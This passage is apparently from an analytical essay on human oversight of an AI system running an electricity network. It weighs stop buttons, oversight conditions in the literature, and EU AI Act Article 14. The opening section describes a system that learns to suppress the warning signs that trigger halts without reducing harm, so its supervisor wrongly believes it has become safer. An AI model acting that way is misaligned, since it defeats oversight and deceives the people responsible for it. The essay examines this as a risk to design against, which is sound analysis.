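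A stop button affects what a system learns only if developers use the halts in training or replace systems that people halt often. They have good reasons to do both, because a supervisor with the imperfect sign is twelve times as likely to halt a harmful operation as a harmless one, so her halts contain information about what to avoid.

But a system can reduce the number of halts by preventing harm or by preventing the sign. Suppose that after a year of such training, harmful operations are as common as before but set off the sign only 10% of the time instead of 60%. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the ratio drops from 12 to the break-even point of 2, and V drops from +0.50 to zero. If false alarms become rarer in the same proportion, V is still only about +0.08. In either case, the supervisor would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the system had become safer.

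The company can guard against this by keeping some signs out of training. The supervisor could still halt the system when the frequency drifts, but developers would base the system's rewards on what engineers later learned about each decision, so the system would gain nothing by hiding the drift. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, this raises q. This approach should work fairly well for blackouts, which are obvious by morning. For harm with no early sign, such as the transformers' faster ageing, the company might have to wait ten years to find out which decisions to reward.

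## Whether the power to stop counts as oversight

The supervisor can't check the network system's work, and the system may learn to avoid her stop button, but she still has full authority to halt it. Researchers disagree about whether that authority makes her an overseer. Many think oversight also requires understanding, while others see some value in the power to stop a system even if the person who holds it knows little about the system.

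### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they list four things a person needs to do that reliably. She needs causal power, meaning that she can do something that would avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise an imminent risk and to tell which action would reduce it. She also needs the self-control to decide on that action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives suitable weight to other people's interests.

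A stop button gives a supervisor only causal power, and not even that if nobody has connected it. Sterz and colleagues call an unconnected button a pseudo-option. A supervisor whose mind wanders during an uneventful shift lacks self-control in their sense, even if she is usually disciplined. If she lets the system run because she fears a reprimand, she lacks fitting intentions.

They allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of her situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her aims. Their example is someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. She needs no opinion about the robot's software. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who knows that a drift of 0.2 hertz usually means trouble has epistemic access to failures that affect the frequency, though not to the mistake in the transformer advice. An overseer can therefore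 get the necessary knowledge from a reliable sign as well as from evaluative competence.

Gaube and colleagues also think that people must understand when to act to intervene well, but they distinguish kinds of oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The supervisor could manage a handover with the frequency rule, but synergy would require her to know which of the system's decisions to trust.

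### Meaningful human control

Critics in the debate about autonomous weapons have made a stricter demand, for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being present and able to intervene is not enough. Their example is a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on, which is close to what the supervisor does under the frequency rule.

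They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision software, quotes a fuller version of tracing, in which that person must have a "proper moral understanding" of the system's actions.

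The person who understands need not be the one who can press the button. The engineers who chose 0.2 hertz knew why that drift matters, so their understanding might satisfy tracing even though the supervisor only reads a number. Tracking depends on the system itself. A network system that prioritized supplying a hospital over an empty warehouse would track people's reasons better than one that ignored the difference, whether or not either had a stop button. On this account, a stop button is neither sufficient nor obviously necessary for meaningful control.

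The account is less helpful when even a system's engineers cannot follow its individual decisions. They may know how often it errs and in what conditions, but it is unclear whether that counts as proper understanding. People may also disagree about whose reasons the system should track. For example, a company that pays for only a tenth of the damage from a blackout does not have the same reasons as the town.

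### False security and misplaced blame

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some relied on officials' discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't do what these policies expect of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

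Green considers only human judgement about particular predictions or decisions, so his evidence is more relevant to overriding outputs than to halting a system when a warning sign appears. But his main argument applies to both. He argues that because officials believe a human check makes a flawed system safe, they approve systems they would otherwise reject.

Suppose that a harmful operation in the worked example causes a loss of 200 instead of 100. Without halts, the system loses about 1.01 per operation, and no sensible regulator would allow it. Halting on the imperfect sign adds about 1.10, which brings the result slightly above zero, so the regulator approves the system. If it then turns out that the supervisor has no such sign, the best she can do is leave the button alone, and the system loses about 1.01 per operation. The regulator would have prevented this loss by rejecting the system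 if it had not relied on the button.

Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed overseers can do the job, and to obtain public approval before starting. Green also argues that officials who would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This is a strong case against relying on an untested power to stop, but a weaker one against the power itself, since a company could meet Green's standard by planting faults and measuring how many lead the supervisor to halt the system.

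Green also objects that oversight shifts responsibility away from the people who chose the system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

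Sterz and colleagues argue that this blame is often undeserved. In their view, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a supervisor with a button but no sign would not be responsible for the blackout. People in an overseer's position seem to feel similarly. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

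An employer or a court may blame the supervisor anyway. But giving someone a stop button does not require holding her responsible for everything the system does. The company could judge her by whether she followed the frequency rule and hold the engineers responsible for the rule itself.

### Acting on what other people know

The button may be useful even to a supervisor who knows nothing, if someone else knows more. A hospital might call to say that its backup generator has failed, or an auditor might discover that the system handles storms badly. The supervisor can then switch the network back to the fixed schedule, which neither of them can do. Courts and government agencies ordered 99 of the 241 stops that Perez counted in his study of AI incidents. A judge can weigh expert testimony about a system without being able to do its work, but an order to suspend the system is useful only if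 someone can carry it out.

According to this argument, stop authority is valuable to a community as well as to the person who holds it. That depends on people being able to reach the supervisor in time and on her being able to tell an auditor from a prankster. At two in the morning, people outside may also know no more about line 4 than she does.

The power to stop a system also lets a company reverse its decision to use it. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of gaining the company 10 a year and a 10% chance of losing it 100 a year. On average, the company loses 1 a year, or 10 over a decade. Now suppose the company can tell from the first year's results which kind of system it has, without judging any individual output, and can switch off a bad one. It then gains 80 on average over the decade, because a bad system loses it money for only one year.

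If the company has let its old methods decay, so that going back costs 500, the gain falls to 30. If the company takes nine years to find out which kind of system it has, the gain is zero. The value of keeping the decision open depends mostly on how soon the results come in and whether the company can still manage without the system. The managers who review the system each year can benefit from keeping it open more than the supervisor, who has an hour.

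### Patients, voters and employees

Some rights to stop something don't depend on the holder making good decisions. A patient who is capable of deciding may refuse treatment even when the refusal is a medical mistake. In 1993 an English court upheld the right of a man with schizophrenia to refuse a below-knee amputation for gangrene. His surgeon had put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%, but he survived. The judge considered whether the man could understand, believe and weigh what the doctors told him, but didn't require him to be able to check the surgeon's prognosis.

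Voters can dismiss a government without giving reasons, and no court will annul the result because they misunderstood the economy. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that what matters most about democracy is that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. That is an argument from results, much like the one for keeping the use of a system open to revision. But many people would think citizens were entitled to dismiss a government of experts even if the experts ruled better, because the citizens are the ones being ruled. The problem of pandering shows only that this entitlement can have bad effects, not that citizens lack it.

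The supervisor does not seem to have a right of this kind over the network, because she would be deciding about other people's electricity, while the patient was deciding about his own leg. If she halted the system only because she disliked being governed by a machine, she would be imposing her preference on a whole town. She has a right to decide about her own conduct, so she may resign or refuse to work with the system, but that doesn't entitle her to shut it down for everyone.

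The supervisor is more like someone a patient has appointed to make his medical decisions. That person has real authority but must use it as the patient would want, and can get this wrong. So the supervisor needs reasons for her halts, and it matters how often she is right.

The townspeople have a better claim. They share one network, so they would have to exercise the right together, perhaps through a council vote to forbid AI control or to accept more short power cuts in return for a lower risk of a long one. The supervisor could then use her button to carry out their decision without judging any output, and the vote would make the halt legitimate.

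When an AI system makes a decision about one person, such as a job applicant, that person may have a claim to human involvement whether or not it improves accuracy. In a podcast summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, argues that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithms but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. This is a reason to have a person listen to them, but not necessarily to give that person the power to stop the system.

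### Stops that don't depend on one person

Perez thinks oversight is the wrong starting point. In his view, it requires a human where the human is the weakest part of the system, and it doesn't help with stops that involve no human. He treats a stop as an institution, for which the law must settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies an interruption and whose knowledge counts.

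Different people or machines can then supply different parts. For the network, engineers could set the frequency limit and software could apply it, while the supervisor dealt with calls from hospitals and outside evaluators examined the logs. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to such evidence. He would also require every site where someone can halt an agent to maintain a working stop, with backup measures in case it fails.

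He points out that some certified flight-control systems can already take over from the crew. Giving a machine that authority has its own dangers, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed. But he is probably right that when a preset limit can catch a failure, the safest stop often needs no human decision at the time.

Perez's position departs less from research on oversight than he suggests. Gaube and colleagues define oversight in a way that allows it to be distributed across operators, developers and compliance officers, and Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk. Dividing up the work also doesn't create knowledge that nobody has. If the engineers and the evaluators all made the same mistaken assumption about long hot spells, the transformers would overheat however well the institution was designed.

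If Fink's reading of the AI Act is right, stopping is close to the centre of what Article 14 means by oversight. Perez quotes her view that Article 14(2) treats the overseer as a "fail safe", someone who deals with the risks that get past the other safeguards. He describes a stop in almost the same terms, as the mechanism that operates when ordinary safeguards have failed, but he treats this as a reason to study stopping separately from oversight.

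The term "fail-safe" may overstate the protection a human supervisor provides, though. A fail-safe valve closes if it loses power, whereas the system keeps running if its supervisor falls asleep. Fink herself warns against relying on a human as the only barrier to disaster, and she examines not only the overseer's authority but also their comprehension and working environment.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a distinction that describes the supervisor's role more precisely. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without her, as when a system needs approval before it acts. It is corrective if the system acts by default but she can prevent or change what it does. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The supervisor's role is corrective, because line 4 goes out of service unless she intervenes.

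Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is always corrective, but that being able to switch a system off isn't enough to make someone an overseer. An overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system, and able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They concede that nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough".

Making her a gate would not solve the problem, for the same reason the half-hourly key did not. If she approved everything without real judgement, Baum and Laux would say she was not overseeing anything. They think a well-prepared switch can protect people better than such a gate.

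An overseer's inaction is evidence for a decision only if she would have stopped a bad one. In the original worked example, where 1% of operations are harmful, the absence of the imperfect sign lowers the chance of harm to about 0.4%, so her silence is mildly reassuring. If she has no sign to look for, the chance stays at 1% and her silence provides no reassurance. A company that told the public "a human was watching" would be truthful in both cases but informative only in the first.

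The engineers who set the frequency limit can also have a corrective role, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, if they can inspect the results and revise the limit. Anticipatory control may remain possible when AI agents act too fast for anyone to supervise each step. But the engineers need some independence from the system. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor whose idea of a dangerous case has gradually shifted to match the predictions of the system she oversees. If the engineers have also learned to judge the network by the system's overload forecasts, they may not notice when those forecasts are wrong.

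### Whether a stop can satisfy Article 14

Article 14 in the European Commission's text requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and paragraph 4 lists five abilities meant to make this possible. Sterz and colleagues match abilities (d) and (e), overriding and stopping the system, to causal power and self-control. They match (a) and (c), understanding the system and interpreting its output, to epistemic access. On their account, an overseer who can stop the system but has no epistemic access is ineffective, so (e) alone can't satisfy Article 14.

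A provider might reply that paragraph 4 requires the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". That wording does allow providers to leave some out. Sterz and colleagues expect that not every measure will apply to every system. They suggest that for software that assesses university applicants, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

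But the qualification appears in paragraph 4, not paragraph 1, so it probably doesn't excuse a provider from making oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as a minimum standard for oversight measures. Paragraph 3 supports this reading, because it requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that nobody can understand needs more oversight, so a provider can't use that difficulty to justify leaving out (a).

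The provider's better argument is that (a) and (c) require less than they seem to. Ability (a) covers only the "relevant" capacities and limitations, and Sterz and colleagues don't think the overseer has to understand every detail. It might be enough for the supervisor to know how often the system errs, that its forecasts are worse in storms, and what a drift of 0.2 hertz usually means. For (c), she has to know what an overload forecast of 90% is, but she doesn't have to know whether it is right. On this reading, Article 14 doesn't require evaluative competence, and her stop can be part of effective oversight as long as the frequency rule works. A court could still interpret "properly understand" more strictly.

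If she has no sign at all, it is hard to see how (e) could be enough. Article 14(2) makes reducing risk the aim of oversight, and an overseer whose best policy is never to press the button doesn't reduce any. The provider could argue that the button still lets the company act on complaints and on accidents elsewhere. A court might accept this where harm builds up over months, but not where a town could lose power within the hour.

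A provider has to comply with Article 14 before putting a high-risk system on the market, so one that nobody can oversee effectively can't lawfully be sold, even though the Act doesn't expressly ban high-risk systems that outperform their overseers. Article 14(1) imposes a duty about design, so a provider in this position should first try to change the system. Narrower permissions, extra sensors, a delay before irreversible actions or an independent second system could each give the overseer a sign she would otherwise lack.

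This reading could bar a system that is safer than the people it would replace. When only one operation in 10,000 is harmful, the system in the worked example gains about 0.99 per operation if nobody halts it, and halting it on the imperfect sign does more harm than good. It would be odd to ban such a system because its overseer had nothing useful to do. The word "commensurate" allows another reading, in which very light oversight may be enough when very little risk remains.

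But the provider would have to show that the risk is that low, which takes tens of thousands of test cases when failures are this rare. If nobody can oversee a high-risk system effectively or show that it is safe, this reading of the Act leads to Green's conclusion that nobody should use it.

Courts have not yet decided any of this, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Technical standards won't settle it either. A provider who follows them is presumed to comply, but a court can still examine whether the oversight is effective, and Sterz and colleagues warn that some standards may not pass that examination.

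Article 14 may not apply to the advice about the transformers. Software that writes an engineering report probably isn't a safety component of the electricity supply, so it may not count as high-risk. The company could then follow the report for twenty years without assigning anyone to oversee the system that wrote it.
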